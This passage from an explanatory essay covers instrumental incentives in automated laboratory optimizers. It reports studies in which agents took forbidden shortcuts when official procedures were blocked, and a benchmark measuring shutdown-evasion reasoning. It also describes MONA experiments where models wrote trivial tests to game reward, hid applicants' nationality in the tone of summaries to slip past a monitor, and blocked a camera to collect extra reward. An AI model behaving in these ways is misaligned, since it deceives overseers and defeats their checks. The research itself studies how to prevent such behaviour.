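| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |
| Same as baseline, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Same as baseline, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to bandits. Agents almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped with the task. They had permission in both versions, so a general willingness to break rules can't explain the difference. In a true bandit, taking extra credits or disabling a shutdown wouldn't help with the task either. The result is also evidence against the worry that models gather resources merely out of habit, at least for these models and tasks.

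Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect on how often agents took the shortcut. In most trials where they took it, they had tried the official procedure first. Telling agents that success was critical did not change that rate. They seem to have responded to what the shortcut could achieve rather than to the task's stated importance.

Two Gemini models from Google accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the procedure in the cloud-credit task was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts on blocked tasks 13 times out of 18. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 out of 18, as did providing an approved way to report the block.

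These results support only part of the instrumental convergence thesis, because each shortcut was useful for one assigned task, whereas the thesis concerns actions that serve a wide range of goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Only 11 trials showed clear signs that a model suspected a test, but models could suspect one without mentioning it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different test, which uses logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions to detect a bias towards its own survival.

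Another question is whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a maths result with the correct one or running code against tests.

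Sixteen saved versions of the model answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues that covers behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive responses |
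|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of RLVR | 46.1% |
| Step 800 of RLVR | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase the behaviour, and the final model showed less of it than before preference training. The behaviour also fell in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

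The decline is better supported than the early peak. A second language model agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but on only 55% of the responses at step 200. The sample is also small. The fall from 25.0% to 11.8% is a change from 19 responses to 9. Alparslan and colleagues report different p-values for this fall in their abstract and main text, but all are below 0.05. The test also scores what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

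The decline may occur because this kind of training resembles a contextual bandit. If we treat each complete answer as an arm, the model receives a problem, chooses an arm and gets a reward, and its answer has no effect on which problem comes next. Such training would never reward a model for gathering resources or staying in operation from one problem to the next. Alparslan and colleagues similarly suggest that RLVR may narrow a model's behaviour around answers that pass the check instead of creating a general pressure to seek power. Neither explanation accounts for the early rise, and testing them would require comparing these models with others trained on tasks where earlier actions change what is possible later.

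## Can a short-sighted optimizer still act on the future?

A short-sighted optimizer maximizes only the next reward, but in a loop with carry-over it can still make choices that increase later rewards. This can happen if its past choices came in long streaks, because its data then mix the effects of one run with those of the previous run. It can also happen if people or software compare many optimizers over whole campaigns and keep the most successful. In a stateless loop, a choice affects later runs only through the information it gives the optimizer, so neither process can favor choices that leave the equipment in a better state.

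### Four combinations of world and optimizer

The world determines whether an action has instrumental value, and the optimizer's design determines whether it responds to that value.

| Loop | Optimizer | Do some actions have more instrumental value than others? | Does the optimizer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Short-sighted | Only for the information they provide | No |
| Stateless | Far-sighted | Only for the information they provide | Yes, by exploring |
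| Sequential | Short-sighted | Usually | Not by design |
| Sequential | Far-sighted | Usually | Yes |

A reactor that resets cleanly and runs on one-step expected improvement belongs in the first row. Adding lookahead moves it to the second, and skipping the wash instead moves it to the third. Many laboratories are probably in the third row, since they run standard Bayesian optimization on equipment with some carry-over. The incentive to act on the future exists there, and it has no effect only because the optimizer doesn't take the future into account.

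### A bandit algorithm that ignores carry-over

The hot recipe yields 80% in a clean reactor but leaves residue that lowers the next run's yield by 5 points, while the cool recipe yields 77% and leaves no residue. A simple bandit algorithm records the average yield of each recipe and chooses the one with the higher average. It does not model residue, so its choice depends on the order of the runs in its data.

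If the order is random and both recipes are equally common, half the runs of each recipe follow a hot run. The hot recipe averages 77.5% and the cool one 74.5%, so the algorithm ranks the hot recipe higher. If the laboratory instead alternates between blocks of ten hot runs and ten cool runs, to avoid changing the temperature too often, nine in ten hot runs follow another hot run, and the hot recipe averages 75.5%. Only one in ten cool runs follows a hot run, and the cool recipe averages 76.5%. The algorithm then ranks the cool recipe higher, as a patient planner would, although nothing in it represents the future.

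In general, the cool recipe has the higher average if the share of hot runs that follow a hot run exceeds the share of cool runs that follow a hot run by more than 0.6. A planner switches to the cool recipe at the same threshold, when its discount rate γ is above 0.6. Streaks in the data can therefore lead a short-sighted optimizer to the same choice as a patient planner.

This preference may not last. Once the algorithm mostly runs the cool recipe, its occasional hot runs start with a clean reactor and yield 80%, which gradually raises the hot recipe's average again. Modeling the carry-over is more reliable. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020), for example, lets each arm's reward depend on past actions through an "impact function".

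### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what learning algorithms do when their choices change the data they later receive, which the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a news site might score its recommendation software on how well it predicts clicks. The software can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. In an automated laboratory, residue from a hot run chosen by the algorithm is also such a shift, but a lamp fading with age is not, because the algorithm's choices don't cause it.

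Auto-induced shift can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes its own predictions false if the drivers brake in time, which is what its designers want. It becomes a problem when an algorithm improves its score in a way its designers did not intend.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A hidden incentive is still present, so changing the learning algorithm can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

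To find out which algorithms keep such incentives hidden, they built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. One is based on the prisoner's dilemma, but the agent plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per round, while one that always defects receives −1/2. An agent with γ above 1/2 should therefore cooperate, and one with γ = 0 should always defect. The test is for short-sightedness, so an agent passes by defecting.

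The other test is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting more than 0.5 raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it at the next step by the variance of the first number. A learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to reduce its error later.

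Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed. In the prediction problem, Krueger and colleagues used gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions a little after each error. In the dilemma, they set γ = 0 and used REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it.

Q-learning with γ = 0 was less reliable. The agent keeps an average of the rewards from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to streaks like those in the reactor example. The agent tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. This makes cooperation look better than it would if the agent compared the two actions after the same previous choice.

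The failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as though it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. In the runs that failed, cooperation could persist for a long time, and Krueger and colleagues still saw it in runs of 50,000 steps. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, because the learner's estimates can reflect effects that its objective leaves out.

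### Selection over whole runs

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it ranks the learners by performance, replaces the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate before training resumes. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learners while each continues its own training.

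The reward function and the value of γ stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. In the dilemma, suppose one learner cooperates in all ten rounds of an interval and another defects in all ten. The outer process ranks them by their reward in the last round, which is 0 for the cooperator and −1/2 for the defector, so the cooperator is more likely to survive. Each learner's own training still favours defection in every round, but the outer process compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect, so it favours those whose choices happened to raise their later reward.

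This can happen without any learner predicting or valuing later rewards. Chance variation produces some learners that cooperate, and selection spreads them. Krueger and colleagues expected failure to be more likely with large populations and short intervals. They reasoned that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and that short intervals give selection more opportunities to act. The results matched both expectations.

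More surprisingly, learners also failed when the outer process copied them after every round, which leaves no long interval for a sacrifice to bring a benefit. The cause again seems to be that a learner's present behaviour is a good guide to its recent behaviour. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the process copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected in the previous round. One round later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the process starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

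Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. Experiments with Q-learning, which has no outer process, showed that streaks alone can cause the failure. They also replaced population-based training with an outer process that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over an interval. This version produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the outer process causes cooperation by taking more of the future into account.

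### Moving learners between environments

One proposed remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates gives up some reward, and the next learner to arrive in that copy benefits. Cooperating then makes a learner score worse than its rivals, so selection no longer spreads cooperation.

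Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without population-based training, and with it, no Q-learning run settled into cooperation. It worked less well with ten learners and copying after every round, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also tried it in a simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the software chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on one article. Seeing an article on a topic makes that type of reader more interested in the topic. Readers also become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. The software is a small neural network trained to predict clicks, and nothing in its design or training refers to changes in the audience.

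They compared 20 copies of this network with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

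Some of this change was inevitable, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommendation affects its readers. The evidence for a revealed incentive comes from comparing networks with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, networks under selection changed their readers more than networks without it. Below 60%, the networks under selection changed their readers less, perhaps because only fairly strong predictors can benefit from an audience that is easier to predict. The results also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests did.

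Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in this simulation. The copies of the site started with the same readers, but their audiences diverged, so a network that had learned to predict one audience could be wrong about the next. A laboratory that rotated its optimizers among several reactors might have the same problem if the reactors had aged differently.

### Choosing an optimizer by its campaigns

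A laboratory that chooses or tunes its software by comparing whole campaigns is also running an outer process. Suppose it tests two versions of a short-sighted optimizer on the reactor with residue. Because their search ranges differ, one settles on the hot recipe and the other on the cool one. Over 20 runs, the hot recipe averages 75.25% and the cool one 77%, so the laboratory keeps the version that settled on the cool recipe. If it had compared them on a single run in a clean reactor, it would have kept the other version. With these numbers, three runs are enough to reverse the choice.

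Selection improves the result here, but it can also favour behaviour that the laboratory doesn't want. In the earlier example of a campaign that ends once any yield reaches 90%, a recipe just below the target produced a far higher total yield than one above it. Choosing software by total yield would therefore favour a version that never reaches the target, even if no version can represent the stopping rule.

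With language-model agents, the outer process might be a choice among prompts or trained models. In the protein experiment with GPT-5, staff bought some of the reagents the model suggested. If a laboratory ran many such campaigns and kept the prompts with the best final results, it might also select for suggestions that staff find persuasive. This selection could make an agent better at gaining resources without the agent planning to.

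Applying the result to laboratories is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues tested simulated environments, none of which represents a laboratory. The effect may also be much weaker in practice. Population-based training copies everything the learners have learned, many times during training, whereas tuning usually adjusts only a few settings. Large populations mattered in the unit tests, and few laboratories can run hundreds of physical campaigns to compare optimizers. Tuning on a simulator makes large populations practical, but if the simulator has no carry-over, there is no delayed benefit to select for.

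Even so, an acquisition function that looks one experiment ahead is not enough to show that an optimizer is short-sighted. That also depends on how the laboratory chose the function and its settings.

### Replacing real outcomes with an overseer's judgement

In a sequential loop, an optimizer that ignores the future will never recharge a battery or protect a reactor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep some foresight without training an agent on the later consequences of its actions.

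Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action may look harmless but sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards that eventually follow an action also reinforce that action, so the agent can learn such a plan even if no person understands it. MONA instead trains each action to maximize

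r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing what follows. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

In the reactor with residue, an overseer who knows about the residue could assign the hot recipe an approval of −5, which lowers its total from 80 to 75 and makes the cool recipe the better choice. An overseer who doesn't know about it would leave the hot recipe ahead. A later effect therefore changes the optimizer's choice only if the overseer accounts for it.

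An optimizer trained with MONA would also have no incentive to accept a lower yield to prevent a shutdown unless the overseer rewarded it for keeping the loop running.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal influence diagrams, which show which variables affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action affects that variable and the variable affects what the agent is maximizing. With ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether the present action is useful, but not to prepare to mislead the overseer later.

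### Three test environments

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very easy tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA-trained model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

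In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4.

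With ordinary training, the model exceeded this 0.4 limit by hiding information about nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, performance stayed near the limit and did not depend on nationality.

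A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the penalty was probably not why the model hid its signals. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still encoded nationality through tone. They suspect it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. An agent that planned only one step ahead and received good approval pushed in a single box, but one that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop.

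### What approval can and cannot fix

The protection depends on not basing approval on real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a separate, unchanging model and checking its decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this led the other model to make the rewarded decision. In a laboratory, grading an experiment by the yields of later runs would bring back the same incentive.

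Limiting an agent's foresight to what an overseer can predict can also make it miss good plans. MONA produces an optimal policy if the overseer's estimates are perfect, but such an overseer would hardly need the agent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player partly with a move that experts first thought was a mistake. MONA would probably not have learned that move. A laboratory using MONA might likewise miss an unusual synthesis whose early steps look useless. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for more capable future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought the risks were still limited.

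MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid a multi-step hack, since an action with a high immediate reward may happen to set one up. Farquhar and colleagues also show that a slightly longer horizon can make the final result worse. In their example, an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that plans two steps ahead earns −91.

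The work on population-based training suggests another possible weakness. If a laboratory trained many optimizers with MONA and kept the ones with the highest total yields, long-term results would influence which optimizers it kept, even though those results played no part in training any of them. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to judge the optimizers by something other than long-term results, or limit how many it compared. This is an inference from the two lines of research, and the MONA experiments did not test it.

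Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked whether a learned model could replace the overseer. He first checked the original comparison between ordinary training and MONA, using the released data instead of repeating the full training. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and perfect approval, it never did so and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

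Heath then trained two simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked the reward but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. He also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once.

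Heath suggests automated science as a future test. Software rewarded for statistically significant results might learn to collect data selectively or to stop an experiment when the results happen to be significant. An overseer that approved of experiments because they reached significance would encourage the same behaviour, but one that approved only of following a preregistered plan might restrict the software too much for it to discover anything.

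## How can a laboratory tell which kind of loop it has, and change it?

A laboratory can start by listing everything its software can alter that lasts beyond one experiment. It can then test for carry-over by running the same reference experiment after different experiments and comparing the results. Detecting small effects takes more runs than most campaigns include, and a test can't detect effects on things the laboratory doesn't measure. Removing a possible link between experiments is therefore often easier than proving that none exists.

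### Listing what lasts

The list should start from the software's outputs instead of the reactor. For each command or message the software can send, someone who knows the equipment should ask what will be different afterwards, how long the difference will last, and whether it could affect a later run's options, result or score. The answers may include:

- residue, heat, wear and old liquid in the equipment
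- stocks of reagents, pipette tips and money
- stored or half-finished samples
- the queue of waiting runs, and the date or rule that ends the campaign
- the data log, the software's own notes and the code that calculates the score
- what staff buy, approve or change after reading the software's suggestions

A laboratory can identify some of these items without an experiment, such as a shared budget or a rule that stops the campaign at a target yield. It needs experiments to test for effects that might or might not exist, such as residue that survives a wash.

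### Reference runs

Suppose a laboratory suspects that hot runs affect the runs that follow. It picks a reference recipe, say 70 °C at a fixed concentration, and runs it many times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to do a hot or a cool run just before it. In a stateless loop, the reference recipe has the same expected yield after a hot run as after a cool one.

The coin matters because an optimizer doesn't choose at random. Suppose a fading lamp lowers scores by 0.1 points per run during a campaign of 60 runs, and the optimizer tries cool recipes in the first half and hot ones in the second. Reference runs after hot recipes come about 30 runs later on average than those after cool ones, so they score about 3 points lower even without any carry-over. An easy way to avoid this is to have the optimizer propose a hot and a cool experiment together and let the coin decide which one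 runs just before the reference.

The number of reference runs needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

where *d* is the size of the carry-over divided by the standard deviation of repeated reference runs. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*.

| Carry-over, in standard deviations | Reference runs per group | Reference runs in total |
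|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 252 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |

The laboratory also has to estimate the noise, which adds one or two runs per group. Even without those extra runs, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 126 reference runs, while the dye-mixing campaigns described earlier had only 48 mixtures each. If every fourth run in a campaign of 48 is a reference, each group has six, enough to detect a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. Repeating a condition also helps to estimate noise and check reproducibility, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out.

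The noisier the process, the more runs a laboratory needs to detect a given effect. If repeated yields have a standard deviation of 2 points, a handful of runs per group is enough to detect the 5-point residue from the earlier example. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it takes 63 runs per group.

A laboratory that finds no difference should report how large the carry-over could still be, because the loop may not be stateless. With 16 runs per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the measured difference, which may be precise enough. In the residue example, the hot recipe led by 3 points on the current run, so a loss of less than 3 points on the next run could not make the cool recipe better at any discount rate. A smaller loss that lasts for many runs could add up to enough to make the cool recipe better.

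Reference runs can miss carry-over in several ways. The reference recipe may be insensitive to it, or the test may omit the only recipe that leaves a residue. If some runs cause the next one to fail, leaving out the failures hides the effect, so the laboratory should count them as results. Slow changes are even harder to detect, because wear that builds up over ten hot runs will barely show after one. The laboratory could instead do a reference run after each block of ten hot or ten cool runs, but getting 16 reference runs per group would take 352 runs in total.

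### Crossover and switchback experiments

Medical researchers face the same problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in random order, usually with a washout period in between. A laboratory with many reactors could likewise run the hot and cool recipes in random order in each reactor. Starting clean, a reactor that runs hot and then cool yields 80 + 72 = 152 points, and one that runs cool and then hot yields 77 + 80 = 157. The 5-point gap is the carry-over, but permanent differences between the reactors add noise to this comparison.

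A switchback experiment divides time into blocks and randomly assigns a single unit to one of two treatments in each block. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the method to agricultural experiments published in 1938 and 1941, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Cochran's 1939 work with the first formal discussion of carry-over in such experiments. Ride-hailing companies now use switchbacks to test a new fare on a whole city, because drivers on the old and new fares would affect each other if both fares ran at once.

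A switchback can show which recipe would do better if the laboratory used it permanently, whereas comparing single runs gives the wrong answer. When hot and cool runs alternate at random, the hot recipe averages 3 points more. If the laboratory uses longer blocks and ignores the first run of each, it compares hot runs that follow hot runs (75%) with cool runs that follow cool runs (77%), and the cool recipe averages 2 points more.

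The laboratory needs to know how many runs to ignore, and ignoring slightly too many is safer than ignoring too few. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) simulated an effect that lasted two periods beyond the current one and added up to 9 units. An analysis that assumed three periods still gave 9 on average but was less precise, while an analysis that assumed one period gave only 6.

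Bojinov and colleagues also propose a way to find out how long carry-over lasts. The experimenter runs two switchbacks, one assuming a shorter carry-over and the other a longer one, and checks whether their estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the simulation, the test of whether carry-over lasted at most one period gave a p-value of 0.35 with 120 periods, and the p-value fell below 0.05 only in the longest experiment, with 2,010 periods. They recommend more than 100 times as many periods as the carry-over lasts, but accept that this may be too many when resources are scarce. An effect that lasts two runs would need more than 200 runs.

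*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) presents a newer test that works with smaller samples. It divides the sequence into sections. To test for effects that last more than *m* periods, experimenters drop the first *m* results of every second section and average the rest. They then check whether these averages differ according to the treatment used just before each section began. To see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large, they redraw those earlier treatments many times using the original probabilities. The false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever form the noise takes.

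The experimenter starts with a small *m* and raises it until the test no longer finds an effect. Every rejected value of *m* is too short, so the test gives a lower limit on how long carry-over lasts but no upper limit. In simulations, the test worked best when the effect began just after the ignored periods and less well when it began later. It can also miss effects that cancel out, such as a residue that lowers one run and raises the next.

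Liu and Zhong assume that future treatments don't affect present results, and offer a separate test of this. The assumption could fail in a laboratory if a technician washes the reactor more carefully when they know that a reference run is next. Hiding the schedule from the technician would prevent this.

Laboratories with several identical reactors can gather comparisons faster. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) groups units by their previous treatment before assigning the next one, so each group contains comparable units that stay on the same treatment.

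### Tests of the Markov property

Reference runs test one suspected cause at a time. A Markov test checks more broadly whether the recorded state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) train one model to predict the next observation from the present state and action, and another to predict the previous observation. The two models' errors should be unrelated if the present state is complete, so related errors mean that the state leaves out information from the past.

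When the test rejects a state, the researcher adds the previous step's measurements and action to the state and tests again. In data from six people with type 1 diabetes, about 1,100 hourly records each, the test rejected states covering one, two and three hours, but not four. An insulin policy based on four hours of history had a better estimated value than one based on a single hour (−52.6 against −90.8, where higher is better). If the test keeps rejecting the state however much history the researcher adds, there is probably a hidden state.

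This test shows only whether the record is complete. A reactor whose sensors record all its residue would pass, yet it isn't a bandit, because the residue depends on earlier runs. A loop can also fail when the optimizer has no influence over anything. For example, if a lamp fades with age and the fading isn't recorded, past results will be informative. Only randomized choices can show whether actions change later conditions.

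The method also requires a fixed rule that chooses actions from the current state alone. A Bayesian optimizer breaks this requirement because it uses all its past data. A campaign of 50 runs is far too short, since the simulated diabetes tests used 10 to 20 patients with 1,344 records each. A flow reactor with a sensor that reads every ten seconds could produce that many records in under four hours, if it changed its settings at random throughout.

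### An algorithm that adapts to a bandit

Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, ask whether software can perform well without knowing which kind of problem it faces. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Their algorithm assumes an MDP that resets every *H* steps. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* steps in total, its regret in a general MDP grows at most in proportion to

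H√(SAT)

leaving out logarithmic factors. If the next state is in fact independent of the current state and action, as in a simple contextual bandit, the growth is only √(SAT). This is about the best that even an algorithm designed for such bandits can guarantee.

The improvement occurs because a mistake in a bandit problem reduces only the immediate reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1, compared with up to *H* in a general MDP. The algorithm adds a bonus to actions it has little data on, and the bonus depends on its estimate of that difference. As the algorithm learns that its actions don't affect which states come next, the estimate and the bonus shrink, so it explores less.

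This theorem is of little use for a short campaign. The full bound includes terms that do not grow with √T, and they become large when one context is rare. With two equally common contexts, ten recipes and H = 10, these terms total about 22,000 units of reward, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each run earns at most 1. The √(SAT) term exceeds them only after about 24 million runs. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but Zanette and Brunskill report no experiments. The algorithm also needs a finite table of states and actions, so it can't handle a continuous range of temperatures.

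The algorithm also does not indicate whether the problem is a bandit. If it isn't one, the algorithm learns to use whatever carry-over exists. This helps performance, but it does not protect a laboratory that wants its software to ignore the future.

### Ways to remove state

The table lists the main ways to make a loop more like a bandit, or to stop an optimizer from responding to any remaining carry-over.

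| Measure | What it removes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting and purging between runs | Old liquid, leftover heat and washable residue | Time and solvent | Wear, depleted stocks and effects outside the reactor |
| A fresh sample, vessel or culture for each run | The history of the sample | Material and preparation time | Shared instruments, and the stock from which the fresh samples come |
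| A fixed number of runs, with an equal allowance for each | Any trade-off between spending now and later | Unused material | Physical carry-over |
| A one-step acquisition function | Deliberate planning for later runs | Sometimes a slower search or a neglected reactor | All the carry-over itself, and the effects of streaks in the data |
| No tuning or selection across campaigns | Selection for delayed effects | Improvements that tuning would have found | Carry-over within each campaign |
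| A fixed list of actions, which separate software enforces | New ways to influence staff, supplies, the score or the length of the campaign | Useful options that the optimizer might have suggested | Lasting effects of the permitted actions |

How long a purge must last depends on how quickly the old state fades. By the same formula as for the chemostat, flushing a well-mixed vessel with five times its volume leaves 0.7% of the old liquid. *Neyman Jackknife* (2026) simulates a slower process, in which a hidden state moves a tenth of the remaining way to its new level each period, and suggests ignoring roughly the first 25 periods after a change. About 7% of the old state remains by then.

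Fixing only the total budget does not remove the trade-off. To remove it in the earlier example with 100 ml of reagent, the laboratory would have to give each of the 12 runs 10 ml and discard whatever a run didn't use, which would take 120 ml.

Running experiments one at a time removes conflicts over equipment and the problem of missing results, but gives up the extra output from overlapping experiments. Wen and colleagues suggest it mainly for expensive experiments, where using fewer runs matters more than finishing quickly.

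Purging is often the least useful of these measures for reducing incentives to seek power, even though it can be the most expensive. An optimizer has little to gain from residue that one wash can remove, compared with what it could gain from controlling supplies or the length of the campaign. A laboratory can often take away that control by changing a few permissions. Chemists may still want the purge because carry-over distorts their measurements.

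### Illustration: a flow reactor

The following laboratory and its results are imaginary. Software chooses the temperature and the amount of catalyst for a flow reactor. A campaign has up to 60 runs but stops early if a yield reaches 90%. All runs share 300 ml of catalyst solution, and each uses 3 to 8 ml. The software can also email a technician to ask for supplies. Each run takes 30 minutes, including a flush with one reactor volume of solvent.

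The list shows three ways the loop is sequential: the stopping rule, the shared catalyst and the email account. The laboratory doesn't know whether hot runs affect later yields, so it runs a reference recipe 16 times after runs at 110 °C and 16 times after runs at 50 °C, in random order. This takes 64 runs, or 32 hours. The reference yields average 74.1% after hot runs and 77.0% after cool ones, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference is 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 4.3, so there is carry-over.

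If the liquid in the reactor mixes completely, a flush of one volume leaves 37% of it behind. The laboratory increases the flush to five volumes and repeats the test, which takes another 53 hours. The difference falls to 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.8. The longer flush adds 20 minutes and 40 ml of solvent to each run, or 20 hours and 2.4 litres to a full campaign. An effect of up to 1.8 points on the next run could reverse a choice between recipes that differ by 1 point, but not between recipes that differ by 3.

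The laboratory then fixes the campaign at 60 runs, whatever the yields. It gives each run 8 ml of catalyst and discards any left over, so the campaign takes 480 ml instead of 300 ml. It removes the software's access to email, keeps using one-step expected improvement, and stops choosing between versions of the software by their total yields.

At the end of the next campaign, the reference recipe yields 3 points less than at the start. Hot runs may have caused a slow build-up on the reactor walls, or the catalyst may simply have aged. The test with single predecessors could not distinguish between these explanations, so the laboratory would have to compare long blocks of hot and cool runs. Hot runs could also be wearing out a pump seal without changing any yield until the seal fails. Nobody records the pump's pressure, so none of the tests so far could have detected the wear.
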